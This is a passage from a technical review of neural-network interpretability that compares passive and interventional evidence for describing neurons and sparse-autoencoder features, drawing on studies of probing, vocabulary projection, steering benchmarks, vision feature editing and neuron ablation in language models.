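Huang and colleagues took the distinction between encoded and used information from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021). Antverg and Belinkov studied two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, in which each layer gives every word 768 activations, one per neuron. They wanted to find which of the 768 neurons matter most for a given grammatical property, such as tense, number or gender.

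To find which neurons encode a property, researchers usually trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. They used the probe to rank the neurons, then judged the ranking by the probe's accuracy when using only the top few. Antverg and Belinkov separated the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe by combining each probe with rankings from other methods. In some cases, one probe did better with a deliberately reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking, so high accuracy can reflect a good probe rather than a good choice of neurons.

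They compared the rankings from two probes, called Linear and Gaussian, with a simpler ranking of their own, called Probeless. For a property with two values, such as past and present, Probeless ranks each neuron by

r = |q(past) − q(present)|,

where q is the neuron's average activation over words with that value.

The researchers intervened on the top neurons in each ranking to find out which ones the model uses. Setting neurons to zero revealed little, because in most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the output, and any errors that did appear were usually unrelated to the property. Shifting the activations worked better. To change a word from present to past, they added a multiple of q(past) − q(present) to each chosen neuron, with larger multiples for neurons higher in the ranking.

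An output counted as a success only if it was the same word with a different value of the property. If the original word is "makes" and the target property is tense, "made" is a success, but "make" and "prepared" are not. With the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting succeeded for 37% of words. Zeroing the same number of neurons succeeded for none and changed only 1% of the outputs. Zeroing alone might have suggested that the model did not use these neurons.

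Probes on small groups of neurons were most accurate with the Gaussian ranking and usually less accurate with Probeless, but Probeless did best with interventions. Antverg and Belinkov give detailed intervention results for three properties in three layers of M-BERT. Gaussian never came first in these nine cases. Probeless had the highest success rate in five and Linear in the other four, but Probeless needed the fewest neurons in eight and tied in the ninth.

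However, the intervention gives Probeless an advantage. It moves each neuron's activation by a multiple of the difference in averages, which is the quantity Probeless ranks by. The activations of the top 50 Probeless neurons therefore tend to move further than those of any other 50, and some of Probeless's success may come from the size of these changes. Probeless is also a passive measure, like token-activation correlation in the GPT-2 XL experiment. Both compare a neuron's activity on different kinds of words without training a classifier or writing a description.

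Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared a passive and a causal ranking of the same neurons in five recent open models. The models had to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. The researchers first used ablation and interchange interventions to find attention heads that mattered for this task. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. In this study, a "neuron" is one entry in the list of numbers that a head outputs.

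The causal ranking sets a neuron to zero and measures the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. The passive ranking uses information gain, which is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt is one of these retrieval questions or simple arithmetic:

IG = H(Y) − Σ_b P(b) · H(Y | b)

Here Y is the prompt type, H is entropy, and b is one of eight ranges of activation values. The researchers also tested how well the top neuron in the causal ranking detects retrieval prompts by itself. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. They then applied the same single-neuron detectors, without retraining, to records from another source.

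| Model | Do both rankings put the same neuron first? | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | No, but same head | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No, different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | No, but same head | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No, but same head | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of the five models. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of prompts. A neuron can have high information gain because it distinguishes questions about websites from arithmetic. This is easier than finding an address in a record, and the ablation doesn't measure it.

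In Qwen3-8B, the neuron whose ablation hurt the answer most carried little information by itself about the kind of prompt the model was reading. It was barely better at detecting retrieval prompts than random neurons from the same head, whose AUC averaged 0.633, while the whole head had an AUC of 1.000. This is the reverse of the toy network, where unit u encodes information that the network does not use.

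In the other four models, the neuron ranked first by ablation was also an excellent detector on the original data, but only one of these detectors did much better than chance on the new data. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons in a head may carry overlapping versions of the same signal, which would explain why two reasonable rankings can put different neurons first. They ablated neurons only one at a time. Ablating several together would help show whether they duplicate one another or each carry a different part of the signal.

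## Sparse autoencoder features described by their triggers and by their effects

GPT-4 described each neuron from text that activated it, and these descriptions poorly predicted which neurons change an answer. Researchers could instead describe a unit by its effects. Most attempts to do this have used SAE features, partly because people want to steer models with them and need to know how an active feature changes the text the model writes.

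A researcher can therefore intervene on a feature either to collect evidence for a description or to test one, whatever evidence that description came from. A description based on an intervention may still get only a passive test.

### Activating text, vocabulary projection and token change

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of evidence for describing features. In each case, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads the evidence and writes the description.

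A sparse autoencoder feature is usually described using its activating text, the sentences from a large dataset in which the feature is most active. This text shows what triggers the feature.

Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, uses only the model's weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector by a matrix, W_U, to get one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. Vocabulary projection applies this step to the feature's own direction, v_f, which for an SAE feature is its column of W_dec:

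w = W_U · LayerNorm(v_f)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before its last step. If the feature's direction went straight to the output, it would promote the tokens with the highest entries in w and suppress those with the lowest. The explainer model receives the top and bottom 50 tokens. Because the calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, it should be most accurate for features near the end of the network.

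Only the third method, token change, involves an intervention. The researchers run the model on 32 random prompts and record its logits, then run it again with the feature clamped to a high value. The explainer model receives the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

Both effect-based methods take much less computation than describing features from activating text. The researchers estimate that, for all the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, vocabulary projection takes about 140 times less computation and token change about 390 times less.

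In the toy network, descriptions based on activating text would label both u and v "dog eye". Descriptions based on token changes would distinguish the two units, because amplifying v raises the output and amplifying u has no effect.

### A test of triggers and a test of effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored every description on two tests. In the first, another language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The feature's activation on a sentence is its highest value at any token. The description passes if the average activation is higher for the first five sentences than for the other five. The test doesn't change the network or an existing text, so it is a passive measure, similar to Huang and colleagues' observational mode.

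The test is also lenient. Under the instructions, the non-activating sentences must have nothing to do with the description, so the test includes no near misses. For example, the GPT-2 XL neuron described as "years 2000 and 2001" activates only on "2000". If each of the five activating sentences mentions one of the two years at random, the description fails only if all five mention 2001, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

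The second test is a unit-side intervention. The researchers give the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it write up to 25 tokens with the feature clamped. They repeat this at two positive and two negative clamping values, chosen to shift the model's predictions by a fixed amount. This produces 12 short texts, and clamping two random features produces two more sets of 12. A judge (GPT-4o mini again) reads the description and all three sets, and picks the set that matches.

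Guessing would give 33%. If the judge recognises the right set for a fraction k of the features and guesses for the rest, the score is

k + (1 − k)/3,

so a score of 49% corresponds to k = 0.24, and a score of 67% to k = 0.50.

A description only has to match better than two random features would, so a vague one can pass if it is roughly right. The researchers also did not distinguish between concepts a feature promotes and those it suppresses.

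### Results

The study covered several thousand SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the version of Llama-3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. Some SAE features come from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and others from the MLP sub-layers, which contain the model's neurons. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the trigger test, then the percentage that passed the effect test. The 95% margins of error are between one and three percentage points.

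| Evidence for the description | Gemma-2, residual features | Gemma-2, MLP features | Llama-3.1, residual features | Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
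| All three, one description | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Descriptions based on activating text beat both effect-based methods, token change and vocabulary projection, on the test of triggers in every column. Effect-based descriptions usually did better on the test of effects, but for residual features in Llama-3.1, activating text did as well as token change and clearly better than vocabulary projection.

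Combining the evidence helped most for SAE features. For the Gemma-2 features, a single description written from all three kinds of evidence beat every individual method on both tests. For neurons, the combinations gained little or nothing. The highest score for neurons on the test of triggers, 89.8%, came from a version of the activating-text method that writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These descriptions scored only 39.0% on the test of effects. Selecting for this passive score improved the result by about four points on the test of triggers and about two on the test of effects.

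Scores on the test of triggers are hard to compare between SAE features and neurons. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so if the description is irrelevant, the feature's average activation will often be zero for both groups of sentences, and the description fails. A neuron's two averages are rarely equal, so an irrelevant description should pass about half the time. This probably explains much of the neurons' apparent advantage.

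For these models, token change did not consistently beat vocabulary projection on the test of effects, even though token change uses the same kind of intervention as the test and vocabulary projection only reads the weights. Token change was ahead in two columns and behind in one, and the difference in the fourth was within the margin of error.

Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. They preferred activating text for triggers, vocabulary projection for effects, and the combination for both. Projection did slightly worse on effects than the automated test had suggested, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues think people may struggle to notice small changes across many short texts. In a separate check, the judge model was better than human annotators at picking the matching set.

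### When a feature's triggers differ from its effects

One feature in the study activates mainly on text about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither observation describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in commercial and social contexts, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

A companion post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a second example, a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B. The feature responds most to words such as "inauguration", "election" and "funeral", and promotes tokens such as "week", "day" and "year". It seems to help the model continue from an event to a time, as in "election year".

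Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of triggers and effects by hand for 100 SAE features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the two descriptions were similar. In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with "election" and "year". In another 23%, the effect was a more general version of the trigger. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The trigger is therefore a good guess at the effect for many features, which helps explain how descriptions based only on activating text can score well above 33% on the test of effects.

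Effects can also help to find triggers. Some SAE features, called dead features, never activate on the dataset used to study them, so there is no activating text to describe them with. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 dead features in Gemma-2 2B, using the features' effect-based descriptions and the tokens the features promote or suppress. Among the residual features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the MLP features. One feature, which vocabulary projection had described as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics", activated on a prompt about player choices in a game.

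But this example is not typical. Only 12% of the revived features responded to a sentence that a language model had written from the description, while 73% responded to a prompt with one sampled token after the start-of-text marker. The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and do not describe comparing these results with results from unrelated tokens. It is therefore unclear how many features would have responded to almost any set of prompts that large.

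### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues used vocabulary projection to decide which SAE features are worth steering with. Both of their scores start from ℓ, the 20 tokens that rank highest in the feature's projection.

The input score is passive. Take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, and let T be the set of tokens on which it is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that also appear in ℓ:

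S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

The output score uses an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers amplify the feature strongly. Let ℓ* be the token from ℓ that the model now ranks highest as the next token, r its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(with amplification) − P(without)

Since |V| is very large, the bracket is close to 1 unless the token ranks far down the list. The score is therefore roughly the probability that amplification gives to one of the 20 tokens.

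Two features from Gemma-2 2B have nearly opposite input and output scores. A layer 8 feature activates on forms of the word "primary", which also rank highest in its projection. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is about 0.000005. A layer 22 feature has forms of "hair" at the top of its projection, but those tokens don't activate it. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. With a well-chosen steering strength, the "hair" feature makes the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues judge that the "primary" feature does not steer the text meaningfully.

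Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. Features in the first half of each network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between had low scores on both measures. Few features scored highly on both.

### What the two scores leave out

When Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" feature very strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, with only an occasional "primary". At medium strength, it continued "She saw a" with text about a teacher who taught the woman's son. The feature seems to affect the output mainly by promoting words that follow "primary", such as "school", which is not among the top projected tokens the paper lists. An output score near zero shows only that amplifying a feature does not make its projected tokens likely as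 the next word. The feature may still promote other words.

The input score has the same limitation. A feature that responds to business news and promotes "war" would have "war" and similar words in ℓ and business words in T. Its input score would be close to zero, although its trigger is easy to describe. The hair feature's score of 0 therefore doesn't show whether that feature has a clear trigger.

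Few features score highly on both measures, which is unsurprising. Such a feature would have to respond to certain tokens and then promote the same tokens as the next word, making the model repeat what it had just read. The exceptions that Arad and colleagues found tend to involve related words. One has forms of "contact" at the top of its projection and "lenses" further down, and steering with it fills the text with "lenses". That so few features score highly on both measures is therefore weak evidence that features with clear triggers lack clear effects.

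A similar doubt applies to the trend across layers. An early feature can influence the output through many later layers, which vocabulary projection leaves out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from vocabulary projection did worse in early layers on the test of effects, which suggests that the projection is less accurate there. Arad and colleagues reply that projections are often coherent even in the first two layers, where many features have high input scores. But this shows that the projection can identify what an early feature responds to, not that it can identify the feature's eventual effect.

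Within these limits, the output score is useful for choosing features to steer with. Arad and colleagues generated short texts with each feature amplified and counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text for all features to between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The output score also helped among features from later layers only, so it does more than identify the layer.

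This success measure counts the same 20 tokens that the output score uses, so some improvement is almost inevitable. A more independent check needs a judge who knows the intended concept but not the projection.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, scores detection and steering separately. Detection, a passive task, means telling from a model's activations whether a text contains a concept. For steering, a language model rates each generated text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

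SAE features lagged behind the best methods at both detecting concepts and steering the model. But methods that detected concepts well did not always steer well. One of the best detection methods was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation vector on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It steered the model far less well than asking the model to write about the concept. The table gives steering scores for two layers of Gemma-2 9B, with AxBench's results in the first five rows and those of Arad and colleagues in the last two.

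| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE feature, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The fifth row is the most direct comparison of triggers and effects. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the SAE feature whose activations best distinguished texts with the concept from those without it. Steering with that feature worked no better than steering with the original feature.

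Choosing features by output score helped. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered result with AxBench's published figures. When they repeated the experiment themselves, scores were higher than the published ones even before filtering, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. Filtering raised these unfiltered scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

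Filtering also changes which concepts count towards the average. AxBench pairs each concept with a feature, so removing a feature removes its concept. The other methods had to steer towards every concept, including those for which the SAE had no effective feature. The filtered scores show that the output score can identify features that steer well, but they overstate how well SAEs would do on an arbitrary list of concepts.

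*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), by Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, proposed two measures for intervention experiments: how often an intervention produces the intended concept, and how much coherence the text loses. For simple, concrete concepts, methods based on vocabulary projection did better than SAEs and probes. Interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that such experiments evaluate methods for steering a model rather than methods for describing a feature. A feature can be hard to steer with even when its description is accurate.

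### Training a model to describe triggers

If the trigger is often a good guess at the effect, better descriptions of triggers might be enough. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *SAEExplainer*, where they used only feedback about triggers to train a language model to describe SAE features.

The researchers insert the feature's decoder direction into their explainer's own activations, instead of giving it activating text, and ask it to describe what the direction represents. The explainer is first trained on existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidate descriptions of each new feature, and another model writes texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Two rounds of training train the explainer to favor high-scoring candidates over plausible ones whose texts activate the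 feature less.

He et al. describe this as testing causal validity, but the feedback comes from entirely new texts, and no experiment changes just one thing in a text or in the network. A description could therefore score highly by naming something that usually appears alongside the real trigger.

They evaluated the descriptions with the two tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, on two layers from each of three models. The figures below are averages over these six layers, calculated from their results.

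| Source of the description | Test of triggers | Test of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| SAEExplainer | 73.5% | 67.1% |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5, a much stronger model, raised the average trigger score by 13 points but the average effect score by only 3. SAEExplainer raised the trigger score by 16 points and the effect score by 8, although nothing in its feedback measured effects. One possible reason is that its input is the decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the network, so it may have information about effects that activating text lacks. He and colleagues did not test this, which would require a version of the explainer with a different input, such as the encoder weights.

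However, GPT-5's descriptions were slightly better than SAEExplainer's on the test of triggers in one layer of Gemma-2 9B and on the test of effects in one layer of Gemma-2 27B.

### Editing a visual feature and looking at the result

The features discussed so far affect text, so a researcher can amplify one and read what the model writes. An image network that outputs only labels or vectors gives the researcher nothing comparable to look at. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) solve this by turning the edited activations back into a picture.

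They studied two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. These networks divide an image into square patches and represent each patch by a vector, h. In the SAE for these vectors, feature k has activation z_k and direction w_k. To edit the feature, the researchers multiply its activation by a factor γ and add only the resulting change to the original vector:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z_k · w_k

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. Keeping the original h avoids adding the SAE's reconstruction errors to the edit. The researchers edit only the patches that account for most of the feature's total activation. A separate decoder network then turns the vectors into an image, so a person or a model can compare images with less and more of the feature.

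The photographs that activated one feature most showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature might have responded to the tail's position or prominence, or to birds in flight. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail became whiter, which favours colour over the other explanations.

Here the intervention supplies evidence for an explanation. Gu and colleagues tested the explanation with a passive task much like the two-photograph task for people. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received the evidence about a feature and two unedited test images, and predicted which image activated the feature more. The two images in each pair had similar overall representations but activated the feature very differently. Each benchmark had 1,000 features, with five image pairs per feature.

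The researchers varied the evidence. The table gives DINOv3's accuracy on two bird species datasets (NABirds and CUB), a car model dataset, and ImageNet. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| High-activation images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| High-activation and edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
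| High- and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Edited images helped a little on birds and cars. On ImageNet, adding them to high-activation images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, and adding them to the other two kinds of images combined lowered it by 0.7 points. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the right image easier to pick without extra evidence. With SigLIP 2, edited images helped slightly on all four datasets.

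### Contrast without intervention

Averaged over the three bird and car datasets and both networks, adding low-activation images to the high-activation images raised accuracy by 6.0 points, while adding edited images raised it by 1.5. Choosing photographs on which a feature happens to be inactive changes nothing in the photographs or the network, although Gu and colleagues call the low-activation images an indirect intervention on the feature. In Pearl's terms, this method compares P(image | u high) with P(image | u low), with no do-operator.

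Low-activation images are useful because they rule out explanations. If an image of a bird in flight doesn't activate the feature, flight alone is not the trigger. Much of the value of an intervention comes from contrasts like this, which a large collection of photographs often already contains.

A random sample of low-activation images may not contain the right contrast. In the toy dataset, unit u is inactive on 50 images, and only one of them shows a dog's face without a visible eye. Five of these images picked at random would include that one 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, the five images would show neither eyes nor faces, so they would fit "dog eye" and "dog face" equally well. Covering the eye in any photograph of a dog would provide the missing contrast.

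The size of the two improvements is also not a fair measure of what intervention can reveal. The task is to tell a high-activation image from a low-activation one, and low-activation examples may help simply by resembling one of the options, an advantage that edited images don't have. Colin and colleagues found this effect in people, who scored up to 60% when the weakly activating images were the only useful references. And if two properties nearly always occur together in photographs, evidence that separates them will rarely change the answer. The pairs in this study were harder than random ones because the images were similar overall, but they were still drawn from existing photographs.

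The edited images were also imperfect evidence. Gu and colleagues checked whether each edit changed the feature's response in the intended direction. For features of individual patches, it did so only 64.4% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Edits were more reliable, at 87.0%, for features of the vector that summarises the whole image, which the researchers edited indirectly through combinations of patch features. An evaluator that sees only the images can't tell which edits worked.

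Researchers could test explanations from edited images by intervention, changing one property at a time in new photographs. For the tail feature, they might whiten the tail in one copy of a photograph and move it in another, then ask the evaluator which copy activates the feature more. An evaluator who had seen only high-activation photographs would have to guess whether colour or position mattered more, even if they could reliably pick the right photograph in the original task.

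## Interventions that succeed without confirming the explanation

If a researcher sets a unit to zero and the answer gets worse, the network depended on that unit's output. The description under test is usually more specific, for example that the unit carries the name of a city. A unit can affect the answer without carrying any such information, so the intervention can have the predicted effect even when the description is wrong.

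### The Lion King neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from one of its demonstrations. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire used an attribution graph, a map of which components contributed to an answer and how strongly, to pick out 18 "Lion King" neurons. When the researchers removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

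Cammarata's main argument in the essay, which doesn't depend on this example, is that researchers can understand most neurons in modern language models directly, without sparse autoencoders. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on thresholds, such as how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

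Cammarata contrasts this with the 1.7% of neurons that his 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret by its most generous measure. In the blog post *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the two figures are not directly comparable. A closer comparison is Cammarata's estimate that he can interpret about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

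Yavuz considers the Lion King demonstration a causal experiment with an appropriate control. But it does not show whether the model needed all 18 neurons, whether other neurons could have had the same effect, or whether the effect carries over to other questions. Yavuz studied these issues in smaller models with different neurons, and does not claim to refute Goodfire's result.

### Twelve neurons and ten capital cities

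In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured how strongly the model preferred the right letter:

margin = logit(right letter) − logit(wrong letter)

All the interventions changed neurons at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Yavuz set every neuron in two layers to zero, one at a time, and selected 12. Six had the largest measured effects, and the other six came next in a ranking by estimated effect, so that the selection wouldn't exclude neurons that are weak on their own. Yavuz then replaced the activations of all 12 at once, with these median results:

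| Replacement | Drop in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons instead | 0% |
| Values from another question with the same right letter | 0% |
| Values from another question with the other right letter | −1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The comparison with random neurons rules out that zeroing any 12 neurons in these layers would do the same damage. Subsets of the group that had large effects on the original questions also had large effects on rephrased ones, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. Zeroing the group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, so its effect wasn't specific to the first ten. The same neuron had the strongest effect on every question, even when the two options were swapped.

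Unlike these checks, the last three rows of the table test whether the neurons carry anything about the question. If the neurons carried the right letter, values from a question with the other letter should have pushed the model towards the wrong answer, but they didn't. If the neurons carried the city, values from any other question should have disturbed the answer, and they didn't do that either.

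The success on new questions even counts against the idea that the neurons represent particular cities. A neuron for Paris should matter for questions about France and make little difference for questions about Sweden, but this group mattered about as much for new questions as for old ones.

Swapping can't detect information that all the questions share, so Yavuz concludes only that there is no evidence that the group carries question-specific content on the questions tested.

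### A neuron that is always at 5

A small example shows how a neuron can be necessary and still say nothing about the answer. Suppose a network answers two-option questions by multiplying two neurons:

y = n · c

A positive y means option A and a negative y means option B. Neuron c is 1 when A is right and −1 when B is right. Neuron n is 5 on every question.

| Intervention | y when A is right | y when B is right |
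|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −5 |
| Set n to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give n its value from the other question | 5 | −5 |
| Set c to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give c its value from the other question | −5 | 5 |

Setting either n or c to zero leaves the network unable to choose, so ablation can't distinguish the two neurons, but swapping their values between the two questions can. Neuron n is 5 for both questions, so swapping it changes nothing, while swapping c reverses both answers. Neuron n is like a radio's amplifier, which is needed for sound but doesn't determine the station. The network uses n even though n encodes nothing about the answer, whereas unit u in the earlier toy network encoded information that the network did not use.

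The 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B resemble n. Their activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed from each neuron's average on other questions by 0.12, so setting them to zero changed them by about 20 times as much as they normally vary between questions.

Neurons like n can also inflate scores that measure how well an explanation repairs the damage from an ablation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had a model simulate neurons' activations from written descriptions, much as Bills and colleagues did. Where the neurons were strongly active, the simulated values recovered 73% of the recoverable ablation damage. For neuron n, the description "always 5" would recover all of the damage without explaining what the neuron is for. A recovery score is therefore easier to interpret next to the score for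 a constant, such as the neuron's average activation. That constant should recover little for a neuron that is usually near zero and occasionally very active.

### From Scar to Simba

Yavuz's second study used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba, the "bridge", and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested them on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models could answer almost all the single steps but only about half of the full questions. The study used the questions that a model answered correctly with a clear enough margin.

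For each chain, Yavuz again selected 12 neurons, this time by how much patching them reduced the margin between the right answer and the bridge. The patched values came from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The table gives median effects. An effect of 1 means the margin has fallen to zero, and a higher effect means the bridge now scores above the right answer.

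| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers that changed to the bridge | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| The same, with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect with values from the matching first step | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect with values from a different chain's combined question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Effect of the same neurons on other chains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

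These neurons are much more closely tied to their content than the ones in the first study. They had little effect on other chains, and patching them raised the bridge's logit and lowered the right answer's. But patching in values from an unrelated chain had about half the effect of the matching values, with wide margins of error. So some of the change from "Scar" to "Simba" comes from disturbing the answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons carry only the bridge.

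Even the matching values don't show that the model represents Simba as a step on the way to Scar. They come from the last token of a question whose answer is "Simba", where the model is about to write that name, so the neurons might only promote "Simba" as the next word. Patching them would then change the answer to "Simba" even if they play no part in the model's two-step reasoning.

The fact that the new answer is the bridge isn't conclusive evidence either. When these models get a combined question wrong without any intervention, they typically give the bridge, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting a separately chosen group of neurons to zero also changed "Scar" to "Simba" and "Paris" to "France". A model whose second step fails may simply output the result of the first. The random control in Goodfire's experiment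 shows that removing just any 18 neurons wouldn't have this effect, but it doesn't show that the 18 chosen neurons carry facts about *The Lion King*.

### How many of the neurons are necessary

A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough for Yavuz to test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In several other chains, a single neuron was enough.

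Two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change the answer. Among the chains whose answer the full group changed, Yavuz found such pairs in 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. The pairs were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4 and 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after looking at some of the data and treats the comparison as exploratory.

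Adding up equal effects would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin is 3.5, patching any four neurons changes the answer, so the group can be divided into three non-overlapping sets that each change it. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight from a group of 12 must overlap. Whether a set looks unique can therefore depend on how close the model was to changing its answer, even when the neurons' effects are the same.

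Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied a similar task, which goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, and they could change the answer by steering these neurons. By itself, a result like this shows that the set is sufficient to change the answer, but not whether another set would have worked too.

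### Values the network never produces

Zero was far outside the normal range of the neurons in the first study, even though it looks like a neutral replacement value. A unit's average may also be a value it never takes, such as 5 for a unit that is always either 0 or 10. Even an interchange intervention can create an unnatural combination of activations, because the rest of the network is processing a different input.

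*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) compares ways of altering prompts for activation patching, including adding random noise to the representations of key words and replacing those words with similar ones. These two methods can lead to different conclusions about which components are important. Zhang and Nanda generally prefer replacing words because noise may put the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

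Strong steering carries the same risk. Suppose the toy network had an extra term:

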